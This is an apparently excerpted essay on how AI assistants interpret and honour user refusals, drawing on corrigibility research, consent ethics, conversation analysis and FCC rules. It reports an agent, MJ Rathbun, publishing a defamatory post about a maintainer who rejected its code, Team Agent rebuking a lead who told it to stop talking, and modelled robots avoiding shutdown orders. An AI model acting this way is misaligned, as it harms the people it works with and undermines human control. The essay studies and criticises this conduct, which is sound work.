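Ruth loses far more if the assistant wrongly ignores her than if it wrongly obeys her. Suppose again that the assistant is 99% sure about the move and that she answers wrongly 5% of the time. If the 99% is correct, moving the meeting whatever she says is worth 9.7 and obeying her is worth about 9.4, so obeying leaves her 0.3 worse off. If the correct figure is 70%, moving the meeting is worth 1 and obeying is worth 6.35, so ignoring her leaves her 5.35 worse off. The assistant would need to be about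 95% sure that its estimate was right for ignoring her to be the better choice.

Ruth and her assistant will also interact repeatedly. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) extends the off-switch game to 100 rounds, with one action worth −1 to the person and another worth +1. The robot proposes the bad action and the person tells it to shut down. It would have no reason to stay on if this were the only round, but with 99 rounds left, it concludes that the first action was unwanted and stays on to propose the second. Ruth's assistant does the same if she turns down Friday and it then suggests Monday.

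Freedman and Gleave solve this by adding another answer, "wait", which rejects the action but lets the robot stay on. If the person chooses "shut down" when "wait" is available, the robot can infer that they don't want its other proposals either. An assistant could offer Ruth separate buttons for "not this" and "stop". The inference still depends on Ruth knowing about both buttons and using them as the designer expects.

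### What an assistant can infer from "stop"

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a general method for such inferences. They treat whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, made with some errors but roughly in line with what they want. When someone switches off a robot, the other option was to do nothing and let it continue. If r is a guess about how much the person values each outcome, the probability that they would press the switch is:

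P(off | r) = exp(β r(off)) / [exp(β r(off)) + exp(β r(continue))]

A larger β means the person chooses more reliably. The robot calculates this probability for each guess and uses Bayes' rule to favour the guesses under which the person's choice is more likely. It can then apply what it learned to other situations. For example, if someone switches the robot off in a panic, it should avoid similar situations in future.

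The result depends heavily on which options the robot thinks the person had. Suppose Ruth says "stop" when the assistant proposes Friday, and the assistant thinks she is equally likely to be objecting only to Friday or to moving the meeting at all. Either way, stopping is worth 0 to her and Friday is worth −1. Monday is worth +2 if she objects only to Friday and −2 if she objects to any move.

With β set to 1, and "stop" or doing nothing as her only options, both explanations predict her answer equally well, so the assistant learns nothing about Monday and the probability that she objects to any move stays at 50%. If the assistant assumes that she could also have said "try Monday", the fact that she didn't is informative, and that probability rises to about 85%. Jeon and colleagues call the choice between kinds of response, such as switching a robot off or correcting it, a "meta-choice".

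A wrong assumption about Ruth's options can also make an assistant too persistent. If a product has a setting that ends all suggestions and Ruth only ever says "No thanks", her assistant might infer that she doesn't mind being asked again. But she may never have found the setting, especially if its name is unclear, like that of Pulse's full off switch. Jeon and colleagues warn that learning from a person's behaviour can do more harm than good if the model of that person is wrong.

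Their method is still useful for working out what a refusal covers. They note that a robot told not to go into the water could comply by never moving, but a person who wanted that would have said so. By the same reasoning, if Ruth tells her assistant "Don't message me during calls," it can probably message her afterwards.

### Refusals and consent

The view that a refusal is a command comes from the ethics of consent. Dougherty (2021) writes in *Consent* that permissive consent releases other people from duties. A surgeon has a duty not to operate on a patient without permission, and a refusal leaves that duty in place.

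In *Permissive consent*, Manson argues that people may use this power on a whim, for selfish reasons or against their own interests. Manson imagines a surgeon who thanks a patient for signing a consent form and promises to take the information into account when deciding whether the operation is permissible. The surgeon has misunderstood what the patient did, because the decision was the patient's. An assistant that hears "No thanks" and lowers its probability from 0.7 to 0.21 makes the same mistake, even if it then leaves the meeting alone.

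Manson's argument draws on *Giving Practical Reasons*, in which the philosopher David Enoch distinguishes between ways of giving someone a reason to act. Telling a companion that the rain has stopped gives them a reason to close their umbrella, but only because they already didn't want to carry it open in dry weather. An order from someone with the right authority creates a new reason. Ruth's "no" works like the remark about the rain on the evidence reading, and like the order on the command reading.

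In another of Manson's cases, a woman wants a suitor to kiss her hand but refuses because a richer suitor is watching. He kisses it anyway. Manson holds that he wrongs her, even though he guessed correctly what she wanted. Philosophers who believe that consent happens entirely in the mind disagree. They say that she had consented and he didn't wrong her, but that he is still to blame because he had no way of knowing she consented. On both views, the suitor should have accepted her answer.

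If Ruth says "No thanks", she withholds the permission the assistant needs to move the meeting. "Stop messaging me" takes back a permission she gave when she set up the assistant, and puts it under a new duty not to message her.

The law protects unwise refusals too. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires others to assume that a person can make their own decisions unless shown otherwise, and an unwise decision is not enough to show it. An assistant following the off-switch game can instead take Ruth's refusal as a sign that she has made a mistake, if it is confident that moving the meeting would be good for her.

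A refusal can count even when the stakes are low. A budget meeting matters much less than a person's body, which medical consent protects, but *The Scope of Consent* points out that people also ask permission where only politeness is at stake, such as before taking the empty seat beside someone on a train. Refusing the seat for no good reason might even be rude, but ignoring the refusal would still be wrong, though much less wrong than operating on someone without consent.

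A person can accept the command reading without believing in a right to autonomy. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) describes two arguments against overriding people for their own good. One is based on that right. The other is that allowing these interventions does more harm than good in the long run, even if some of them help. Carey's example supports the second argument, since a faulty assistant can be just as confident as a sound one.

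### Mistaken refusals and harm to others

Suppose Ruth refuses to move the meeting because she thinks her dentist appointment is next Thursday, when it is this Thursday. The philosopher John Stuart Mill discussed a man about to walk across a damaged bridge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a "soft" paternalist would allow others to hold him back by force if they couldn't warn him because they shared no language. On this view, the force is justified only to make sure he knows about the danger.

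The assistant has no such language problem. It can tell Ruth that the dentist confirmed this Thursday and then accept whatever she decides. It should do this only when it has a specific fact that she seems not to know. Otherwise, it could treat every refusal as a chance to persuade her again.

Ruth's mistake doesn't entitle the assistant to move the meeting either. Even if a refusal based on a false belief didn't count, she wouldn't have said yes. The case is harder if the assistant already had permission. If she told it months ago to resolve all clashes automatically, and now stops it because she has the wrong week in mind, then under the command reading it must leave the clash in place. If she has also told it to stop messaging her, it can't correct her, and she may miss the appointment.

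Sometimes the person refusing lacks the capacity or authority to do so. Milli and colleagues say that a self-driving car should let its owner take over in the snow but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident. So an assistant that treats a refusal as a command still has to judge whether the person is entitled to decide, but it can't count disagreement with its own plan as evidence that they aren't.

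A refusal may also harm someone else. Suppose the assistant, with Ruth's approval, has told four colleagues that a meeting is now on Friday. Ruth then moves it back to Thursday and says, "Don't write to anyone else." One colleague is planning to travel in for the meeting on Friday. Ruth can decide what the assistant sends in her name, but she has no right to waste her colleague's day. The assistant can point out that the colleague still expects a Friday meeting and leave Ruth to tell them about the change. That is enough when the harm is a wasted journey, but not in an emergency, when there may be no time to persuade her.

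### Obeying first and learning only restraint

A refusal can be treated as both evidence and a command. Even if Ruth's "no" is binding, her assistant still has to work out what she refused, and evidence helps with that. An assistant that combines the two readings obeys at once and uses the refusal as evidence only to become more restrained.

If Ruth says "No thanks" when the assistant offers to move a meeting, the assistant leaves the meeting where it is. It may also infer that she dislikes having software write to her colleagues, and stop offering to do that. It may not move the meeting anyway on the guess that she was just busy, or offer Monday because it thinks that day would suit her better. The assistant may use inferences from a refusal to limit what it does unprompted, but only Ruth can lift those limits.

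*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a similar structure for AI agents in general. The agent has five goals in strict order. Deference to people comes first, keeping their access to the off switch comes second, and doing its task well comes last. No amount of success at the task can make up for a loss of deference. In Horvitz's rule, this is like treating action against a refusal as infinitely bad. The paper proves a limit on how likely the agent is to violate its safety goals, even if it has learned each goal slightly wrong. But the ranking doesn't help if the assistant fails to recognise a refusal.

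Carey's results suggest why an assistant needs a separate goal of preserving people's access to the off switch. When Carey changed the robot in the earlier example so that it always obeyed an order to shut down, the person could get an average of 0.9 from a game that had previously been a losing one. But when the faulty robot could go around the place where the person could give that order, it did. An assistant that must obey every "no" could likewise learn to avoid hearing one, by writing to Ruth's colleagues before it asks her or by asking when she is unlikely to reply. Rewarding an assistant for shutting down creates a different problem, since a large enough reward made Carey's robot shut down even when it was working properly.

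The combined position gives up some help that Ruth would have wanted. In the earlier example, where the assistant was rightly 99% sure and Ruth was wrong 5% of the time, always obeying left her 0.3 worse off per decision. She would lose more if she made more mistakes or if the assistant understood her better. Milli and colleagues also hope robots will eventually earn the right to disobey, but under the combined position, no record of good guesses would entitle the assistant to overrule her.

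It also gives up some chances to repeat an offer. When a new message arrives from the dentist, the assistant may tell Ruth about it if she hasn't refused such messages, but it can't repeat the offer while her refusal still applies. Because each refusal can only make the assistant more restrained, a few wrong inferences could leave it saying very little. Ruth may not notice, since she can't see the offers it has stopped making.

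## Recognising and answering an explicit refusal

An assistant can obey a refusal only if it recognises it, and people seldom refuse with a plain "no". Conversation analysts, who study recordings of everyday talk, have found that people turn down offers and invitations in fairly regular ways. In *Just Say No?*, Kitzinger and Frith (1999) used this research to criticise courses that teach young women to refuse sex with a clear, unexplained "no".

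### How people say no

People usually accept an invitation quickly and simply, sometimes before the other person has finished speaking. A refusal tends to start with a pause and a word such as "well". The person then softens it with thanks, a compliment or an apology, and gives a reason. In one recording, Mark invites Jane to dinner on Saturday. Jane waits 0.4 seconds, says "well", and replies that "it'd be great but we promised Carol already". People usually say that they can't accept, which is less hurtful than saying they don't want to.

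Listeners often react to just one of these signs. A pause of 0.2 seconds can make a speaker expect a refusal and improve the offer. One speaker tells some guests they can stay, hears nothing for 0.4 seconds, and adds that there is plenty of room. Another asks someone to make a phone call, gets a feeble "yeah", and begs, "Please". Kitzinger and Frith point out that trying to persuade someone shows that you have understood their refusal.

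Kitzinger and Frith also held focus groups with 58 female school and university students, who knew these conventions well. The students felt that a bare "no" to sex would sound arrogant or make them feel foolish, so they preferred to give an excuse or say "maybe sometime in the future". Kitzinger and Frith argue that men understand such refusals in other situations, and that those who claim to have misunderstood one about sex are excusing their own behaviour. The study's data came only from women, but O'Byrne and colleagues (2006) later found support for the argument in two focus groups with young men.

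A company can also benefit from misunderstanding a refusal. If its assistant lets Ruth decline offers only by pressing "Maybe later", and treats each press as a request for a reminder, the company can repeat every offer she turns down.

Text messages lack some of the cues that reveal a refusal in speech. A pause of 0.4 seconds on the phone can suggest a refusal, but a gap of an hour between text messages may only mean that Ruth was busy. Her wording can still show that she is refusing. Suppose the assistant offers to move her budget meeting and she writes, "Thanks, but I think everyone's planned around Thursday." She has refused without using the word "no", by thanking the assistant, hedging and giving a reason.

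The assistant should not treat Ruth's reason as a problem to solve. If it checks the four calendars and reports that everyone is free on Friday, it does the same as the speaker who had plenty of room, and Ruth must invent a better excuse or be blunter than she wanted to be. The same goes for "maybe later". If she means it literally, she can come back to the offer herself, as long as the assistant keeps it where she can find it. "Ask me after lunch" is different because it requests another message at a particular time.

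### How well language models recognise an indirect no

Researchers have tested language models on indirect answers in general, but much less on refusals. *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (Winkler, Blaschke and Plank, 2026) collects 438 questions and indirect answers from film and television subtitles. In one, somebody asks "You hungry?" and gets the reply "Just black coffee for me", which counts as a no.

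Two experts labelled 100 of the English answers, choosing from six labels that included "yes", "no" and "lacking context". Their agreement was moderate, at 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.70 when the researchers counted only clear cases of yes and no.

Winkler and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini write questions with indirect answers and label them. When a researcher relabelled 100 pairs in each language, the model's labels were right for 65% of the English pairs, 55% of the Bavarian and 45% of the German. The human experts agreed well on both "yes" and "no", but the model was less accurate on "no" than on "yes". An assistant with that weakness would tend to miss refusals. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so current models probably do better.

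Larger models seem to understand indirect messages better. In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) found that larger models' interpretations were closer to those of humans. They mention "I have a lot of work to do" as a way of declining an invitation, but they tested only requests for information, requests for guidance and expressions of feeling, and had no separate category for refusals. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025) found that models had more trouble with indirect instructions because they relied heavily on the literal meaning. Such a model could miss what Ruth meant if she wrote, "My phone hasn't stopped buzzing all morning."

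Models also refuse differently from people. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 90% of language models' refusals are explicit, only 3% begin with an explanation, and none are hedged. A developer who tests an assistant only on refusals this blunt will learn little about how it handles Ruth's.

In some cultures, a clear "no" can also be a polite preliminary to accepting. Under the Persian custom of taarof, an employee whose boss offers coffee should decline at first and accept when the boss insists. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) tested five models on 450 role-play scenarios, most of which called for taarof. When taarof was called for, the models behaved appropriately 34% to 42% of the time, compared with 81.8% for native Persian speakers and 42.3% for non-Iranians. Writing the scenarios in Persian raised DeepSeek V3's score from 36.6% to 68.6%.

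This is weak evidence that an assistant should repeat its offers to Persian speakers, because Gohari Sadr and colleagues tested how models act in human roles, such as employee or taxi passenger, and not whether people practise taarof with software. Taking the first "no" at face value also does little harm, because someone who declines an assistant's offer can ask for it a minute later, whereas a guest who declines tea may have to wait for the host to insist. Anyone who would like the assistant to insist can tell it so.

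### What an angry message may contain

An angry message can contain a complaint about one offer, a refusal of a whole kind of offer, or a demand to disengage. Each calls for a different reply:

| Ruth writes | What the message contains | A fitting reply |
|---|---|---|
| "What a time to ask! I was presenting." | A complaint about one offer | "Sorry. I've dropped the suggestion." |
| "I'm sick of you rearranging my diary." | A refusal of a kind of offer | "I've stopped suggesting changes to your meetings." |
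| "Leave me alone." | A demand to disengage | "I've stopped. I won't message you unless you write first." |

The complaint is mainly about timing, so the assistant should also hold future messages while she is presenting, but it can keep helping with her calendar. The refusal covers help with her calendar but not, for example, a warning that her train is late, while the demand to disengage covers both.

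One message often contains a complaint about timing, a refusal and a demand to disengage: "I was presenting! I don't want my meetings moved. Leave me alone." The assistant should act on the broadest part, here the demand to disengage. If it responds to the complaint, the mildest part, it will apologise for its timing and try again after the presentation, although the user has told it to leave her alone.

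How angry a user sounds is a poor guide to what they are refusing. They might swear about a single badly timed message, or calmly write, "Please don't contact me again." An angry user also doesn't need a paragraph about how frustrating this must be, which would only give them more to read.

### When a question becomes another interruption

Suppose Ruth writes, "Stop it with the meetings." She probably wants no more suggestions about any meeting, but she might mean only the current one. The assistant could ask which she means, but the question would be another message about meetings.

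Suppose she loses 3 by having to answer the question, on the same sort of invented scale as before. If the assistant wrongly drops all suggestions about meetings, she loses 4 because she misses some she would have liked. If it wrongly keeps making them, she loses 6. With a 70% chance that she means all meetings, the expected loss is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for the broad reading and 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 for the narrow one, so the assistant should take the broad reading without asking. With these losses, no probability would justify the question, because even at 40%, where the two readings are equally bad, the expected loss is only 2.4.

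If the harm to her from wrongly dropping all the suggestions is 12, perhaps because she relies on them to avoid missing hospital appointments, asking becomes the best choice when the probability is between 50% and 75%. So a clarifying question is justified when the assistant is quite unsure and both possible mistakes are serious. But if she wrote "Stop messaging me", the question would break her instruction, and the assistant should not ask it whatever the calculation shows.

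Instead of asking, the assistant can often state what it has done: "I've stopped suggesting changes to any of your meetings." If that is too broad, she can correct it. If she ignores the message, she still gets the quiet she probably wanted, whereas ignoring a question would leave the assistant as unsure as before.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that language models recognise when a question is ambiguous but rarely ask what the person meant. Not asking is usually a fault, but after a refusal it may spare Ruth a message, as long as the assistant doesn't quietly choose the interpretation that lets it carry on.

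### Team Agent, the teammate told to stop talking

Some workplace assistants work with whole teams, and anyone on the team might tell them to be quiet. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Team Agent at a large technology company. More than 20 teams used it over five months, and together the people and the agent produced over 41,000 conversational turns. Team Agent took part in group chats and shared documents, filed bug reports, scheduled meetings and sent private messages, often unprompted. Its developers had instructed it to be friendly and sociable so that people would treat it as a teammate.

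In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams, choosing some who liked Team Agent and some who didn't. The interviewers hadn't helped build it, but they worked for the same company as its developers, who are also among the paper's authors. The interviews give detailed examples of what went wrong, but they can't show how common each problem was.

One participant described an engineering lead who told Team Agent to "stop talking" in a channel the whole team used. Team Agent privately thanked the lead for the feedback but added that "as a team member I would appreciate you take this offline". The reply impressed the lead, who shared a screenshot with the group. The participant liked it too, took it as a sign that Team Agent had feelings, and thought such messages encouraged good behaviour.

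Other people disliked it when Team Agent commented on their behaviour. One "freaked" out when it took a sarcastic joke seriously and privately objected to its tone. Another felt a need to be "super positive all the time" to avoid its complaints. These messages differed from the one the lead received, but the accounts suggest that a reply one person finds charming could easily upset another.

The reply was a bad answer to "stop talking", even though the lead enjoyed it. It added a message when the lead had asked for fewer, and it turned a request about Team Agent's behaviour into a criticism of the lead's manners. Taking such requests offline would also hide them from the rest of the team, who may have wanted Team Agent to be quiet as well. Qadri and colleagues don't report whether Team Agent then stopped talking in the channel.

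Team Agent's replies could also be too brief. When another participant told it to stop responding so much, it answered, "Sure." The participant had no idea what, if anything, had changed in its memory. The reply didn't specify which responses would stop, so the participant could find out only by waiting to see whether it still talked too much.

Team Agent's offers could also be awkward to refuse. When colleagues were having a lively debate in the chat, it sometimes suggested a meeting. One participant pointed out that somebody then had to reject a meeting with a colleague, although neither of them had wanted one. Some people avoided Team Agent altogether by ignoring it or setting up private chats without it. That gave them some peace, but it also moved conversations out of the space the team was supposed to share.

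### The agent that attacked a maintainer

An agent called MJ Rathbun responded to a refusal with much more hostility in February 2026. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers with little supervision. Rathbun had proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a human who understands any new code.

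Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that Rathbun then researched his past work and published a blog post about him. The post called him prejudiced and insecure, and presented invented details as facts. Willison (2026), a programmer covering the case at the time, reports that Rathbun replied to the rejection with a link to the post. Rathbun later apologised, but kept proposing changes to other projects.

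The person who set up Rathbun came forward anonymously. They denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared, and said they usually answered Rathbun's reports with instructions such as "you respond, dont ask me". Rathbun's personality file included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Push back when necessary". After the attack, they told it to act more professionally but left it running for another six days.

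Nobody can fully verify this account. Shambaugh found that Rathbun published the post eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, which suggests the activity was automated. He estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without its operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an agent.

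Rathbun mainly argued that Shambaugh should have judged the code on its merits. The code may have been good, but the maintainers were still entitled to refuse it, just as Ruth may keep her meeting on Thursday for a bad reason. An agent told to push back when it is right will often do so, because it will usually think its offer was good.

Developers may also encourage persistence in less obvious ways. *Sell More, Play Less* (2026) presents a 1,805-scenario test of how well language models sell financial services and consumer goods. Part of the score depends on how likely the simulated customer seems to buy. Salespeople often treat a hesitant "no" as an objection to overcome, and a company that optimised its assistant for such a score could teach it to do the same.

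### What a good acknowledgement contains

These failures suggest that an assistant should answer a refusal briefly. If Ruth turns down the offer to move her meeting, "OK, I've left it on Thursday" is enough.

The reply should state what has stopped or will stop, which "Sure" failed to do. A specific statement lets Ruth notice if the assistant has misunderstood her, and gives her something to hold it to later. The statement must also be true. A language model can write "I won't suggest this again" when nothing in the product has changed, so the software should record the refusal first and then generate the reply from that record. Ideally, Ruth could open the record and check it. It is harder to decide how far the refusal extends and how long it lasts, but the reply should at least state what the assistant has decided.

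The assistant's reply to a refusal should be short because the user has just said that she doesn't want to hear about the subject. For the same reason, it should appear where she refused, without making her phone buzz again. After "go away", a small label reading "Paused" might work better than a sentence.

The assistant shouldn't argue. If Ruth seems to have missed a fact, the assistant can add it in one sentence: "I've left the meeting on Thursday. Your dentist has confirmed the same afternoon." If it added that Friday would be much easier for everyone, it would be trying to change her mind. Asking why she refused is little better, since she would have to come up with a polite excuse.

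The assistant should not appeal to Ruth's feelings, or to any it might seem to have. Saying "I was only trying to help" invites her to reassure a piece of software and makes it harder for her to refuse next time. A plain "sorry" is fine when the assistant has interrupted a presentation, but a long apology would invite the same reassurance.

The reply to a refusal shouldn't contain another offer. "No problem! Shall I try Monday instead?" and "Would you like me to remind you tomorrow?" both give the user a second thing to refuse. A small link to the user's settings is acceptable if they can ignore it.

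### Who can refuse for a group

The engineering lead told Team Agent to stop talking, but other people in the channel may have found the agent useful. One participant compared it to an intern with nine people "telling them what they should be doing". Those instructions will sometimes conflict, so an assistant cannot always obey all nine people.

Much of the conflict disappears if people refuse only on their own behalf. Anyone on the team should be able to stop private messages to themselves, whatever their manager thinks of the assistant. Teams could configure a list in Team Agent so that it started private conversations only with people who had agreed to them. Yet one participant complained about its private messages and didn't remember anyone on the team accepting them. Qadri and colleagues suggest that such a safeguard depends on how a team's administrator sets up and explains the list.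 An assistant could reduce the risk of unwanted messages by asking each person for permission once, before sending anything else, and treating anything short of a yes as a no.

A refusal is harder to honour in a shared channel, because Team Agent can't mute its messages for just one member. If only the lead can silence it, everyone else has to put up with it, but if anyone can, one annoyed person could remove it from a channel used by 1,500 people. A reasonable compromise is to let any member pause its unprompted messages and let the group decide in its usual way whether to resume them. Members who still want help can tag the assistant. It should announce the pause in the channel without naming the person who asked for it.

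One person's refusal sometimes reflects a decision their group has already made. Shambaugh was applying the Matplotlib maintainers' policy on AI contributions, but Rathbun treated the decision as Shambaugh's own prejudice. Even a polite agent would be wrong to look for another maintainer who might say yes.

People outside the group can refuse too. If Ruth's assistant writes to a colleague about Friday and he replies, "Please don't have your bot email me", Ruth can't overrule him by telling the assistant to carry on, though she can still write to him herself.

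## How far and how long a refusal holds

Once an assistant has recognised a refusal, it has to decide which offers the refusal covers and when it ends. People rarely specify this when they turn something down, but they do when they set a do-not-disturb rule on their phones. Such a rule is a refusal made in advance, with stated limits on time, topic or sender and sometimes with exceptions.

### Do-not-disturb rules on phones

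Apple's version, Focus, lets people choose whose notifications still reach them and from which apps, according to the *iPhone User Guide*. They can also have a Focus start at a set time, at a certain place or when they open a particular app. Ruth could have one that starts when she gets to the office and lets only her colleagues through. Android has similar filters, according to Google's *Limit interruptions with Modes & Do Not Disturb on Android*, and people can choose whether the quiet lasts 15 minutes, two hours or until they turn it off.

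Both systems allow exceptions. On an iPhone, each Focus has a switch that lets through "time sensitive" notifications, which according to MacRumors include someone at the door, a food delivery and a ride pickup. Android can let a call through if the same person rings twice within 15 minutes. An older edition of Apple's *iPhone User Guide* describes the same exception with a limit of three minutes.

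The exception for repeated calls works because calling again takes some effort, and few people bother for something trivial. An assistant can send a second message without effort, so a repeated message isn't a sign of urgency and shouldn't be let through. For the same reason, an assistant shouldn't be free to label its own offers as time-sensitive.

Apple's *How to turn Do Not Disturb off or on* describes an optional feature that reads notifications and lets through those it classes as important, but anything the phone's owner has specifically allowed or silenced stays that way. An assistant could treat Ruth's refusals similarly, and use its own judgement only on matters she hasn't decided and has left to it.

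Total silence doesn't suit everyone. In *Productive, Anxious, Lonely* (2017), Pielot and Rello asked 30 volunteers to turn off notification alerts on all their devices for 24 hours. The volunteers felt less distracted and more productive, but also less connected to other people, and some worried that they couldn't reply as quickly as others expected. About two-thirds intended to change how they managed notifications, and two years later half of the participants were still following through on those plans.

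Fitz and colleagues (2019) compared several notification schedules in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*. People who received notifications in three batches a day felt more attentive and more in control of their phones. Those who received none got few of these benefits and felt more anxious about missing something.

Most of the worry about slow replies probably doesn't apply to assistants, since nobody is offended if Ruth ignores a piece of software. But she might still fear missing something. If she has asked only for quiet, and not for the offers to end, an assistant could ease that fear by keeping the offers it has held back in a list she can open when she likes.

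### When a refusal has no stated limits

Suppose the assistant texts Ruth at eight in the morning, offering to move Thursday's budget meeting, and she replies "No thanks." She might be refusing this one change, all help with meetings, texts before work or every unprompted message. The assistant needs a default for such cases, and each possible default leads to a different mistake:

| What the refusal covers by default | Likely mistake | How Ruth finds out |
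|---|---|---|
| This offer | She has to refuse many similar offers | The next one arrives |
| This topic | She loses some help with meetings that she wanted | She misses something or checks her settings |
| This channel | The same offer arrives by email | She reads the email |
| Everything | She loses unrelated help, such as warnings about late trains | She may never find out |

The narrow defaults annoy people more, but people notice the mistake and can correct it. A broad default can deprive Ruth of help for months without her knowing, so it is safe only if the assistant tells her what it has stopped and keeps a list where she can turn things back on.

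Apple's Workout Buddy, a voice that encourages people while they exercise, shows how tiresome a narrow default can be. In *I've Heard the Future of Consumer AI*, Selland (2026) describes hearing an unfamiliar, "relentlessly chirpy" voice at the gym, after apparently agreeing to the feature while clicking through a software update. Selland spent much of the next few workouts searching the iPhone's menus for a way to stop it, and asking Siri only added to the confusion. The switch was in the Workout app on the watch and applied to only one type of exercise, so turning the voice off for weightlifting left it on for the elliptical machine.

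Apple gives its talking workout coach a separate switch for each kind of exercise, so a person who does eight kinds has to turn it off eight times, and again if they take up another. Apple may have had a good reason for this, since a runner might want encouragement that a weightlifter doesn't. But someone who finds the coach intrusive while lifting weights will probably find it intrusive on the elliptical too, and Apple could have kept the separate switches and added one that covered every exercise.

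A sensible default is for a refusal to cover the smallest category of offers that the person would recognise as one thing. Ruth's "No thanks" would then cover moving the budget meeting to any day, whichever channel the assistant uses to ask. If the assistant repeated the offer by email or suggested Monday instead, it would be limiting her refusal by distinctions she did not make. If she later turns down a change to a second meeting, the assistant has good reason to stop suggesting changes to any of her meetings.

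The refusal should also apply on all of Ruth's devices. Apple can copy Focus settings to all of a person's devices, but not the filters that control what each app shows, so a rule set on a phone may apply only partly on a laptop. If Ruth has several agents from the same company, a refusal given to one may need to apply to the others. Under American do-not-call rules, a request to one company covers its affiliates only if the person would reasonably expect it to, according to the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft order from the US communications regulator. That test is useful here too, and Ruth would surely expect "Stop messaging me" to cover all her agents.

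Some refusals end by themselves. Ruth's refusal to move Thursday's meeting no longer applies once Thursday has passed, and "Not today" ends at midnight. "Stop suggesting changes to my meetings" has no natural end, so it should last until she withdraws it. If it expired after a month, she would have to repeat it twelve times a year. She may lose help that she would welcome in a new job if it never expires, but she can withdraw it whenever she likes. The assistant shouldn't write to ask whether she has changed her mind, because asking would itself be an offer of the help she refused.

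A user doesn't withdraw a refusal just by making a new request. If Ruth says "Leave me alone" on Tuesday and asks about the weather on Wednesday, the assistant should tell her the weather without mentioning the budget meeting.

### What American law does with "stop"

American regulators have adopted both a broad and a narrow default for unwanted calls. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act requires companies to get consent before making most robocalls, which include automatically dialled calls and texts and calls with an artificial or recorded voice. Rules from the FCC (2024) let people withdraw consent in any reasonable way and gave companies up to ten business days to comply. One refusal would also end all of a company's robocalls that required consent, whatever their subject.

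The FCC postponed this last part twice and never enforced it. According to the FCC's draft order, a person who stopped payment reminders would also have lost fraud alerts, security codes and warnings of power cuts, often without realising it. Banks, utilities and consumer groups all wanted a change, and nobody who commented opposed one.

The FCC's final order came out on 1 October 2026, with an effective date of 25 November, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*. A company may now treat "stop" as covering only the category of informational message the person was answering. But if the person was answering an advertisement, their refusal ends all telemarketing robocalls and texts from that company.

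An assistant could make a similar distinction. A warning about a clash in Ruth's calendar mainly benefits her, so a narrow default might serve her well. A suggestion to upgrade her subscription mainly benefits the company, so one refusal should end all such suggestions. Otherwise the company could divide its advertising into many categories and make her refuse each one.

The FCC accepts that some people will now have to refuse informational messages more than once, but considers this burden minimal. Selland's trouble with Workout Buddy suggests that the burden depends on how many categories a company divides its messages into. The new rules don't require companies to offer a way to stop all messages at once, but the FCC is asking for comments on whether they should. The last replies are due on 28 December.

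Companies may also now require people to refuse in a particular way, provided they state it clearly in the call or text. One permitted method is a reply containing one of seven terms, such as "stop", "cancel" or "unsubscribe". A company that chooses this method can lawfully ignore "Please leave me alone." That might be reasonable for software that only matches keywords, but not for an assistant that can hold a conversation.

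A sender may text a person to confirm their refusal. The 2024 rules allowed this text to ask which kinds of message the person meant, and if they didn't answer, the sender had to stop all messages that needed consent. The FCC's September draft omits this provision. The draft allows a text that "merely confirms" the request and contains no marketing, and presumes that the person consented to the text if it arrives within five minutes of the request. Gayed (2026) reports in *The FCC Rewrote Its Robocall Rules Before They Ever Took Effect* that the final rule keeps the five-minute limit.

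There is still disagreement about what should happen when someone is asked how much their refusal covers and doesn't answer. Two industry groups and the National Consumer Law Center have proposed rules that would, in effect, treat silence as a refusal of everything. An association of electricity companies objects that customers may not want that, and the FCC has asked for comments on the objection.

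These rules weren't written for assistants and may not cover one that texts its own user. But an assistant faces the same problem if it asks Ruth "Just this meeting, or all of them?" and she doesn't reply. It should assume she meant all of them. She has just refused something, so another offer is more likely to annoy her than to help, and she can still ask for help with a meeting herself. The electricity companies' objection is stronger for warnings about danger, which need a separate rule.

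### How software stores a refusal and loses it

An assistant that interprets Ruth's refusal correctly on Tuesday can still violate it on Friday if it has lost the record. It can keep that record in three places.

The simplest record of a refusal is the conversation itself. A language model has no memory of its own between replies, so before each reply the software gives it the earlier messages to read, including Ruth's "no". But a long conversation may no longer fit in what the model can read at once, so many agents replace older messages with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary leaves out her refusal, the model cannot know about it. An OpenClaw agent lost an instruction from its user this way in 2026. Even a refusal that stays in the conversation can lose its effect. *Visible but Not Avoided* (Chen, Chen and Vong, 2026) cites research that found models follow prohibitions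 less reliably as a conversation grows longer.

A refusal can outlast the conversation if the assistant saves it to memory. The assistant writes a note such as "Ruth doesn't want her meetings moved", and the software adds it to later conversations. This can still fail if the software doesn't retrieve the note at the right moment or if the note is too vague. Even a clear note doesn't prevent the model from offering to move her meetings.

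A hard setting works outside the model. Ordinary code checks each outgoing message against a list of things Ruth has refused and blocks any match. A phone's do-not-disturb rule works like this, silencing notifications regardless of their content. However, the check depends on identifying which category a message belongs to. Code can easily block all texts before nine, but to block "suggestions to move meetings" it may need a model to label each message, and the model can make mistakes.

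Chen and colleagues tested whether models avoid options when they can see that those options were already rejected. Three language models tried to improve a program that operates phone apps. In each of 30 rounds, the model chose one of 40 possible changes. The software tested the change and kept it only if the program's accuracy rose by more than two percentage points. The model could see a record of either recent attempts or all previous ones, including failures.

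The models chose a failed change again in 329 of the 924 rounds where at least one was visible. Mistral Small 3.2 did so in about two-thirds of its rounds, and Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL each in about a fifth.

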